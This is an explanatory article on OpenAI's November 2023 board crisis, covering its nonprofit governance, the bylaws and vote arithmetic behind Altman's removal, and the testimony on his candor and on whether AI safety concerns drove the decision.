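# Board crises and leadership conflicts at AI companies

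## A board's authority over a chief executive, and how OpenAI was set up

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make the dismissal last because nearly all the staff threatened to quit and the main investors wanted him to return. Other AI companies have since had leadership conflicts in which founders resigned, research teams split off and investors revolted. To understand these conflicts, readers need to know who has the legal right to make which decisions in a company, and why that right sometimes has little effect.

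### Boards, executives and stockholders

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the business and cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay and approves the largest transactions. The chief executive does most of the rest, including hiring the other managers and preparing much of what the directors read before they meet.

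Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board has therefore usually acted within its rights even if dismissing the chief executive was a mistake. Stockholders who object can elect different directors or, in some circumstances, sue on the company's behalf.

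A nonprofit has no owners. OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware nonprofit at the top of the OpenAI group, has no stock under its certificate of incorporation, which California's charity regulator received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). It therefore has no stockholders to elect the board, and the sitting directors elect new ones. The directors also owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors' wealth. In an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) described it as a duty to the nonprofit, to its mission and to the public as beneficiaries, with the usual standards of loyalty and care.

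The difference is clearest in who can take directors to court. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, makes this comparison in opposing OpenAI's plan at the time to transfer control from its nonprofit to a for-profit company. In the nonprofit, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the directors' duty to the public. In the for-profit company, only stockholders could have sued to change the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have had a financial stake in the outcome. The letter makes a good case that the nonprofit's directors were freer than most to put the mission first. But a board without stockholders also lacks the people who would ordinarily replace it if it did badly or resolve an even split.

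### Formal authority and effective power

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. Effective power is the ability to make a decision hold, or to block or reverse someone else's. The two often belong to different people, and economists have modeled one reason for this.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, presents a model with a principal, such as a board, and an agent who works for it, such as a chief executive. The principal has the right to choose among several projects. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both put effort into finding out. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks its own favorite. If only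 the agent is informed, the agent recommends a project, and the principal, which has no better information, approves it as long as their interests overlap enough. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. For example, suppose a board understands the decision one time in five and an executive understands it nine times in ten. The board approves every project that goes ahead, but the executive's choice prevails 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the time.

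In this model, closer supervision discourages the agent from looking for good projects, because the agent gains less by looking when the principal is more likely to overrule them. A board can therefore have a sensible reason to stay somewhat uninformed.

OpenAI's directors had few ways to raise E, their chance of becoming informed in Aghion and Tirole's model. They were unpaid, and the nonprofit's original bylaws required only one board meeting a year. They had a right to inspect the books and records, but they depended heavily on Altman, the man they were supervising, to know what was going on inside the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking, reported that the directors worried they could not supervise him effectively without a clear picture from him. The board publicly complained that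 he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms is a complaint about who controlled the information.

The basic model ends when an informed principal overrules the agent, so it doesn't cover what people do after a decision they dislike. The standard work on that is Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how customers and members respond when a firm or organization gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them, and suggested that competition was part of the trouble because the customers who cared most, and would have complained loudest, had already switched to trucks. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice time to work. But voice carries more weight when the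 people complaining could credibly leave.

An exit threat combines the two, because someone threatens to withdraw something a company needs unless a decision changes. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2020 and founded its rival Anthropic simply exited. The OpenAI employees who wrote to the board in November 2023 threatened to leave, which let them bargain over the decision while they still had their jobs.

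Directors can vote to dismiss someone, but they directly control very little of what an AI company needs to operate. The vote works only if the people who control the rest go along with it or cannot coordinate against it. Executives have information, which they can share slowly or selectively. Employees have their labor, which is hard to replace when few people know how to build the most advanced AI systems. Investors have capital, and data center owners have the computing power needed to train new models and serve customers. Governments can withhold legal permission, for instance by opposing a charity's restructuring.

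### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation dedicated its property irrevocably to charitable purposes and ruled out private gain. Donors gave $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain*, but OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would not be enough. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. To raise the money, it had created a new kind of company, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board.

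The cap limited investors and employees to a return of up to a multiple that each of them negotiated in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

By 2023 several legal entities stood between the board and the business. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and through it controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft, the largest backer, had a minority economic interest in that company. Investors put money into the companies lower in the structure, but the nonprofit at the top kept the votes. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate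 Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described the same structure in September 2025, shortly before a restructuring replaced it.

OpenAI's leaders had meant it to work that way. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. An investor of Microsoft's size would normally ask for and get a board seat, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out, but OpenAI's board did not need to offer one. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, stressed that Microsoft therefore could not tell OpenAI what to do, despite having invested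 billions of dollars.

In May 2023, Altman presented OpenAI's structure to Congress as a set of safeguards. He said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, that independent directors formed a majority of the board, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". This accurately described formal authority at the time, but the terms did not oblige investors to put in more money or researchers to stay.

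### The board's members, 2015 to 2023

In November 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who was helping to found OpenAI, that the first board would be the two of them and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and that the three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. OpenAI later published the email. But OpenAI's earliest tax filing, for 2016, lists the directors as Altman, Musk and an OpenAI employee named Chris Clark, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The form that reached California's regulator in August 2017 lists the same three. Musk left in February 2018.

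By March 2019 the board had eight members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn whose charitable foundation had invested in the new capped-profit company; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

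Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, joined the board in 2021. That autumn, OpenAI's website stopped listing Karnofsky as a director and began listing Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber infers from their shared connection to Open Philanthropy that Karnofsky chose her for his seat, which is plausible but a guess. OpenAI's 2021 tax return lists ten directors because it covers everyone who served at any point in the year. If Toner replaced Karnofsky, nine served at once. Loeber found no changes during 2022, so OpenAI entered 2023 with nine directors.

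Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023, and nobody replaced them. The six remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. If an independent director is one who is neither an executive nor an employee, only three of the six were independent, so independent directors no longer held the majority that Altman had described to Congress.

### Votes for a removal

The bylaws in the 2017 filing took effect in January 2016. They allow the board to remove any officer "with or without cause", subject to any rights in an employment contract. The directors therefore needed no particular reason to dismiss Altman, although the procedure was more awkward.

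A majority of the directors present at a board meeting could dismiss Altman. Any two directors could call a special meeting, but they had to give every director, including Altman and Brockman, at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or email. The board could also act without a meeting by written consent, a signed document that takes the place of a vote. But every director had to sign it, so Altman could have blocked it by refusing.

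A separate provision offered a way around the requirement for unanimous written consent. The directors were also the nonprofit's only "members", a role that in other nonprofits may belong to a wider group of supporters. A majority of members could remove a director by written consent, with or without cause and without prior notice. Anyone who stopped being a director immediately stopped being a member. So four of the six could first sign a document removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Those four would then be the entire board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

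The known facts fit this route. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on 16 November 2023 that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Altman and Brockman both lost their board seats. However, the exact sequence is an inference from bylaws that were almost eight years old by then. OpenAI must have changed them in at least one respect, because they limited the board to seven directors and it had eight by 2019. The Economist relied on the 2016 version when it explained the directors' powers in November 2023.

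Secrecy was a large part of the attraction, because two days' notice of a meeting would have given Altman a chance to shut down the directors' discussions. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 in a lawsuit that Musk had brought against Altman and others, covers why Sutskever sent a critical memo to the three independent directors and kept it from Altman. He thought that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

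A majority is the smallest whole number above half. Altman and Brockman counted toward the total, since nothing in the bylaws excluded a director from a vote on his own seat. If both of them were certain to vote no, the arithmetic changed like this as the board shrank:

| Directors in office | Votes needed for removal | Directors besides Altman and Brockman | How many of those could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
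| 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In one way the smaller board made removal harder. A nine-member board could have passed the motion even if two of the seven directors other than Altman and Brockman had refused, but on the six-member board all four had to agree. Who left did help the four, because on a board of nine they would have needed one more vote, from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. They would already have had a majority on a board of seven, so the third departure was not numerically necessary.

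A lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever about a newspaper's statement that he had waited for board dynamics that would allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever confirmed it and said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this happened after several departures in quick succession, though he could not remember exactly who had left. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but would not call it planning, because before the departures it "was not feasible".

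This testimony is good evidence about Sutskever, who was under oath and confirming something unflattering about himself. It is weaker evidence about the other directors, and his long wait does not show that all four plotted for a year. Bloomberg reported that board members began discussing Altman's removal only in the autumn of 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often that year.

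The six directors failed to agree on who should fill the board's empty seats. Electing a director took a majority of the members present, which meant four votes if all six attended, so neither the three employees nor the three outsiders could elect anyone without a vote from the other group. In a company with stockholders, the next annual election could have broken such a tie. At OpenAI, only the same six people could vote, and under the bylaws each director stayed in office until a successor was elected, so the stalemate could have gone on indefinitely.

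In October 2023 Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper she had co-written, which included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, Bloomberg reported. OpenAI said that the report's account of Altman's conversations with other directors differed significantly from his recollection. Removing Toner against her will required four of the board's six votes. Sutskever testified that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. With Brockman's support as well, Altman would have had three votes, and he would still have needed D'Angelo or McCauley unless Toner agreed to resign. Her departure would have left a board of five, on which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have formed a majority and filled every vacancy with people of their choosing. But Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would also have been a majority, and Altman does not seem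 to have known that Sutskever had been thinking for a year about removing him.

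## What OpenAI's board said about its chief executive's candor

The four directors gave no examples when they publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor. Two days later, in a statement that Field quotes, they defended his dismissal and said his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The examples came out slowly. Toner gave several in a podcast interview in May 2024, and she, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati later testified in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

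Candor means telling the board what it needs to know, without false statements or misleading omissions. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was untrue. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the speaker knew and what the board could expect to hear. Some complaints about Altman are of a different kind. An executive who tells different people different things may deceive all of them without saying anything provably false. An executive can also resist oversight openly, for example by trying to replace an inquisitive director.

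McCauley's deposition comes closest to a list of the incidents that counted against Altman. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), a selection from the unsealed evidence, includes an exchange in which a lawyer named six incidents and she agreed that all of them had counted against him: his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, a claim about approvals for GPT-4, an undisclosed test in India, the release of ChatGPT, a claim about Toner, and a claim about legal advice on the model GPT-4 Turbo. She was mostly agreeing with the lawyer's wording, so the exchange is better evidence of what influenced her than of the details of the incidents. Altman rejects the whole charge of dishonesty. At trial he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

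### Information the board did not get

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had little wish to help the directors supervise him. Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis has close ties to Musk through her job at Neuralink and as the mother of four of his children (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026), but her account agrees with Toner's.

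"The entire board" can hardly be literally true, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors and worked at the company releasing ChatGPT. The complaint is that nobody told the directors who did not work there. In Altman's favor, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and boards do not ordinarily expect notice of every product. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about Toner's podcast interview.

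The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. In Toner's account, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked, and he emailed the board. The directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. They worried at first about OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI was giving the fund's companies money and engineering help that might never benefit those investors. They then worried about Altman's position, because OpenAI had been counting him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI, even though he was the chief executive.

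Altman responded to this allegation by testifying that he never received any money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had temporarily been its general partner, the party that legally controls a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and having anyone else in the position would have caused tax problems. If his account is right, he was not enriching himself, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to learn of his role through D'Angelo's questions.

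Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a related charge about Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake, but he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His statement to the Senate was therefore accurate about his direct holdings but left out the indirect interest.

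The evidence about India is weaker. McCauley agreed that Altman had failed to disclose that a GPT-4 test was released in India without a review by the deployment safety board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that reviewed models before release. Her one-word answer does not establish who released the test or when Altman learned that it had skipped the review, so it does not show that he knowingly withheld this information.

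### Statements that witnesses call false

McCauley also agreed that Altman had told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Her complaint makes sense only if at least one of them lacked approval. The safety board's records should show how many it had approved and when, so this allegation should be among the easier ones to check. Altman could have made an honest mistake. Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and loose procedures make it easier to be wrong about what has been approved.

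The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has stronger evidence. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots to that effect. Murati knew at first hand what each man had told her, but she could not know everything they had told each other, so a misunderstanding between them remains possible.

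Musk's lawyers went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but the evidence for that is weaker. Sutskever, who had included the episode in a memo to the directors, testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the committee or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there.

In the dispute over Toner's October 2023 paper, the directors accuse Altman of inventing support for her removal in a private conversation. Altman had some reason to object to the paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. But according to Field and Lopatto (2026), also in The Verge's live coverage, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that director said she never had. McCauley testified in her deposition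 that she was that director, and that Altman claimed she had said Toner should "obviously" leave.

McCauley is the best witness to what she said, but the account of what Altman said depends on what Sutskever remembered or passed on. According to OpenAI, Altman remembered these conversations differently. The allegation is serious because, if Sutskever believed that McCauley wanted Toner out, he could have supposed that Altman already had the fourth vote he needed. The Ringer (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to get them where he wanted.

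### Different messages and resistance to oversight

Murati complained more broadly that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She testified that he set executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. She had raised some of these complaints with him long before the dismissal. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that constant panic and changing priorities were producing chaos. She wrote that he often told her both that a team was failing and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she wouldn't hear about them from others.

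Murati wrote the document nearly fourteen months before Altman's dismissal, so she can't have written it to justify that decision. But most of what it describes is poor management. She testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

Sutskever's examples are also mixed. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also complained about Altman's response to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. By Sutskever's account, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Putting off a decision is not lying, although two rivals who each believe the chief executive is on their side may both end up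 feeling deceived.

McCauley testified that people in the company were copying Altman's dishonesty, which had produced a "culture of lying". Her claim about the staff was based partly on what others had told the board.

The directors saw more direct evidence of resistance to oversight in their own dealings with Altman. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already discussed conflicts in detail and had decided that a director should not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models, which Quora did not do. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's role as both customer and director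 was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about the problem before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had either not spoken to D'Angelo or had said only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director after seeing GPT-4 demonstrated in the summer of 2022. The emails should confirm or refute most of this account, but the motive is Toner's inference.

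Toner also accused Altman of delaying the appointment of new directors. The board considered four AI safety specialists, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. Toner said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. However, he may have honestly preferred commercial experience, and a deadlock also depends on the other side not giving way.

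Altman also suggested contributing several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, whom he still expected to return to the board. Toner saw this as "total disregard for the board's independence". It was a poor idea, since a director who has taken that much money from a chief executive can hardly supervise him. But Altman told the directors about it and dropped it when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, so it is weak evidence of concealment.

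### Sutskever's memos

Toner testified that the process leading to the dismissal started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever's account in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* fits with hers. After he talked with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Reuters reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition supports only that he had been considering Altman's removal for that long and wrote the memo when the directors asked for it.

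On the first page of his 52-page memo about Altman, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Later sections covered the claimed legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, rivalries among executives, and what Sutskever called "subtle retaliation" against Murati for criticizing Altman. The memo's screenshots included text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had thought dismissing Altman was the appropriate response.

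Other accounts give a length of about 70 pages, a figure from an investigation by The New Yorker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) reports that the figure covers memos about both Altman and Brockman. Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman, which would account for the other 18 pages or so.

Sutskever sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak. When asked what he thought would happen if they did, he called it "a generalized concern". The Altman memo still became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and Sutskever's lawyers have a copy of the other memo.

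Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. An OpenAI lawyer went through the people named in the memo and asked Sutskever which of them he had spoken to. He had not asked Kwon about the legal advice or spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. He said it hadn't occurred to him to talk to these people and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo he had suggested the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

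Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had learned no facts that changed his view. Murati had firsthand knowledge of her own meetings with Altman, and the memo was accurate where her account was. But the directors could not treat the 52-page memo as independent confirmation of what she said, because it drew largely on her account. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

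The weakest material concerned Altman's earlier career. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The Washington Post reported in November 2023 that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder and Altman's mentor there, had asked Altman to leave. In May 2024, Graham denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He said its leaders had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and Altman had agreed that they should find someone else to run the incubator.

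Toner alleged in her podcast interview that managers at Loopt, a location-sharing company that Altman co-founded, had twice asked its board to fire him for deceptive and chaotic behavior. She had not worked there, so this too was hearsay. Loopt's board evidently did not act on any such request, because Altman ran the company until the payments firm Green Dot bought it in 2012. During the trial, Molo cited complaints from people at Altman's earlier companies, and Altman maintained that he was honest.

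### Altman's answers at trial

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied that he believed so. Molo then asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman said, "I have heard people say that." Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) takes its headline from his fullest answer, in which he said he believed he was both honest and trustworthy.

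Altman refused to concede that the board had dismissed him for lying and said he felt badly about the "misunderstandings" with it. Misunderstanding could plausibly explain some incidents, such as the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, where the dispute is over what one person told another. It is a less convincing explanation for the Startup Fund and ChatGPT, where the directors complain that he told them nothing.

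Altman testified that when the directors dismissed him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why they thought so. Toner acknowledged that the board had also not let him or Brockman give their side before it decided. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so jurors never had to decide whether Altman had been honest with his board.

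### Why the directors cited a pattern

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". In 2024 she had said that they took so long because Altman could always offer an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident. After years of this, she said, all four directors concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

It makes sense to consider the incidents together. Suppose a director thinks each of McCauley's six incidents has a 70% chance of being innocent. None would justify a dismissal on its own. But if the incidents are independent, the chance that all six are innocent is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

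The directors also did not need to prove that Altman had lied, since they could dismiss him without cause. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. Even so, the principle is hard to dispute, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports has a problem whether the cause is deceit or carelessness.

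The calculation holds only if the incidents are independent. If the six were either all innocent or all not, because they came from one unreliable source or shared one innocent cause, the chance of innocence would still be 70%. In reality, they were partly independent. Murati supplied the evidence about legal advice and much of the material on rivalries among executives. But the directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, D'Angelo's emails had revealed who owned the fund, and McCauley knew what she had said about Toner. They therefore had a case of some weight even without the memos.

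Another difficulty is that a chief executive tells a board hundreds of things over several years, and anyone who collects the worst of them can make a discouraging list. Directors who already distrust someone are also likely to see ambiguous conduct as further reason for distrust, as Toner may have done with the contribution to Hurd.

A charge of this kind is also hard to answer. Altman could have produced the committee's record of approvals for GPT-4 or asked Kwon to describe his legal advice, but he could not rebut a pattern of incidents that nobody had described to him. Employees and investors could not judge the charge either. The directors could have strengthened their case by checking two or three incidents thoroughly and leaving out the rest. But that would have required questioning people such as Kwon and Lightcap, who worked for Altman and might have warned him.

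## Whether disagreement over AI safety caused the firing

Because the directors did not explain their decision in November 2023, many people guessed that it was about AI safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Toner had ties to the movement. In a post announcing her resignation, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

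People who say that the firing was about safety may mean that a particular model or discovery alarmed the board, that the directors thought OpenAI was releasing and selling its technology too fast, or that the directors did not want someone they couldn't trust in charge of such a technology. The evidence for these claims varies greatly. Firing Altman required the votes of all four directors, so a motive that only one or two of them had cannot explain the result on its own.

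### The Q* reports

On 22 November 2023, the day OpenAI reinstated Altman, Reuters offered an explanation for his dismissal. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Given a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve only certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, but one source said the results had made researchers very optimistic about what would follow. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks.

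The Reuters story relied on two unnamed sources, who described the letter as only one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to questions. Reuters first reported that Murati had told employees the letter prompted the board's actions. In the revised version, an OpenAI spokesperson said her message had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

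An unnamed source told The Verge that no such letter reached the directors and that OpenAI's research had nothing to do with the dismissal, 9to5Mac reported. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions. Altman said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*. The word "leak" suggests that the project was real, which hardly anyone disputed, but not that the directors acted because of it.

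The timing made the story seem more credible than it was. On 16 November Altman told a summit in San Francisco that in the past couple of weeks he had been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back". The board dismissed him the next day, and *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) said that a breakthrough may have contributed. But the four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on the day of the speech, and by then Sutskever had been considering his removal for at least a year. McCauley's six incidents do not include Q*. A letter may have existed and added to someone's unease, but there is no good evidence that it changed a vote.

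### Pace and commercialization

There is better evidence that people at OpenAI disagreed about how fast the company should move. The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* (2023) reports that employees had argued before the dismissal about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting afterward, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever thought Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly. Their interpretation of a colleague's question is weak evidence of what Sutskever thought, and weaker evidence of what the other three directors thought. The two sources for the Q* story also said the board's grievances included a concern about commercializing advances before understanding the consequences.

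Sutskever had other reasons to be unhappy. Bloomberg reported that Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever took his case to board members. In one section of his memo, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he accused Altman of "undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub [Pachocki] against Ilya". This looks more like a dispute over who would run research than one over how fast to release it. But the events of October cannot have given him the idea of removing Altman, since he had already been considering it for most of a year.

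Altman was also pursuing ventures outside OpenAI. He sought billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company that would compete with Nvidia, and he courted Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chairman, about developing an AI device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Sutskever and his allies opposed these efforts. Their reported complaint was that Altman was making unfair use of OpenAI's name, not that a new chip company might have sped up AI development by making computing power cheaper. Zilis testified that she was similarly uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion Energy, a nuclear start-up in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. They had disclosed their investments, but the idea still "felt super out of left field" to her, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business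 Insider. These objections concern conflicts of interest and business judgment.

Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported that opposition to Altman's commercial strategy came to a head at OpenAI's developer conference in early November, where Altman presented GPT-4 Turbo and a way for customers to build their own versions of ChatGPT. Toner told a podcast in 2024, Fortune reported, that the directors were already discussing Altman's future in October, during the dispute over her paper. The conference may therefore have hardened opinions, but it came too late to have started those discussions. GPT-4 Turbo is also the model on which, by Murati's account, Altman misreported the legal department's advice. Someone at OpenAI could have been angry that the model came out too soon or that Altman had said something false about its review, and an outsider could easily have confused the two complaints.

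The directors' choice of successors is also evidence against the idea that they wanted to slow AI development. They first appointed Murati, who testified that her issue with Altman was not safety but "Sam creating chaos". They then reportedly approached Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang, the head of the AI data company Scale AI. Neither was an obvious choice for slowing development. After both declined, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

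In a post on 20 November, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he was not crazy enough to take the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models".

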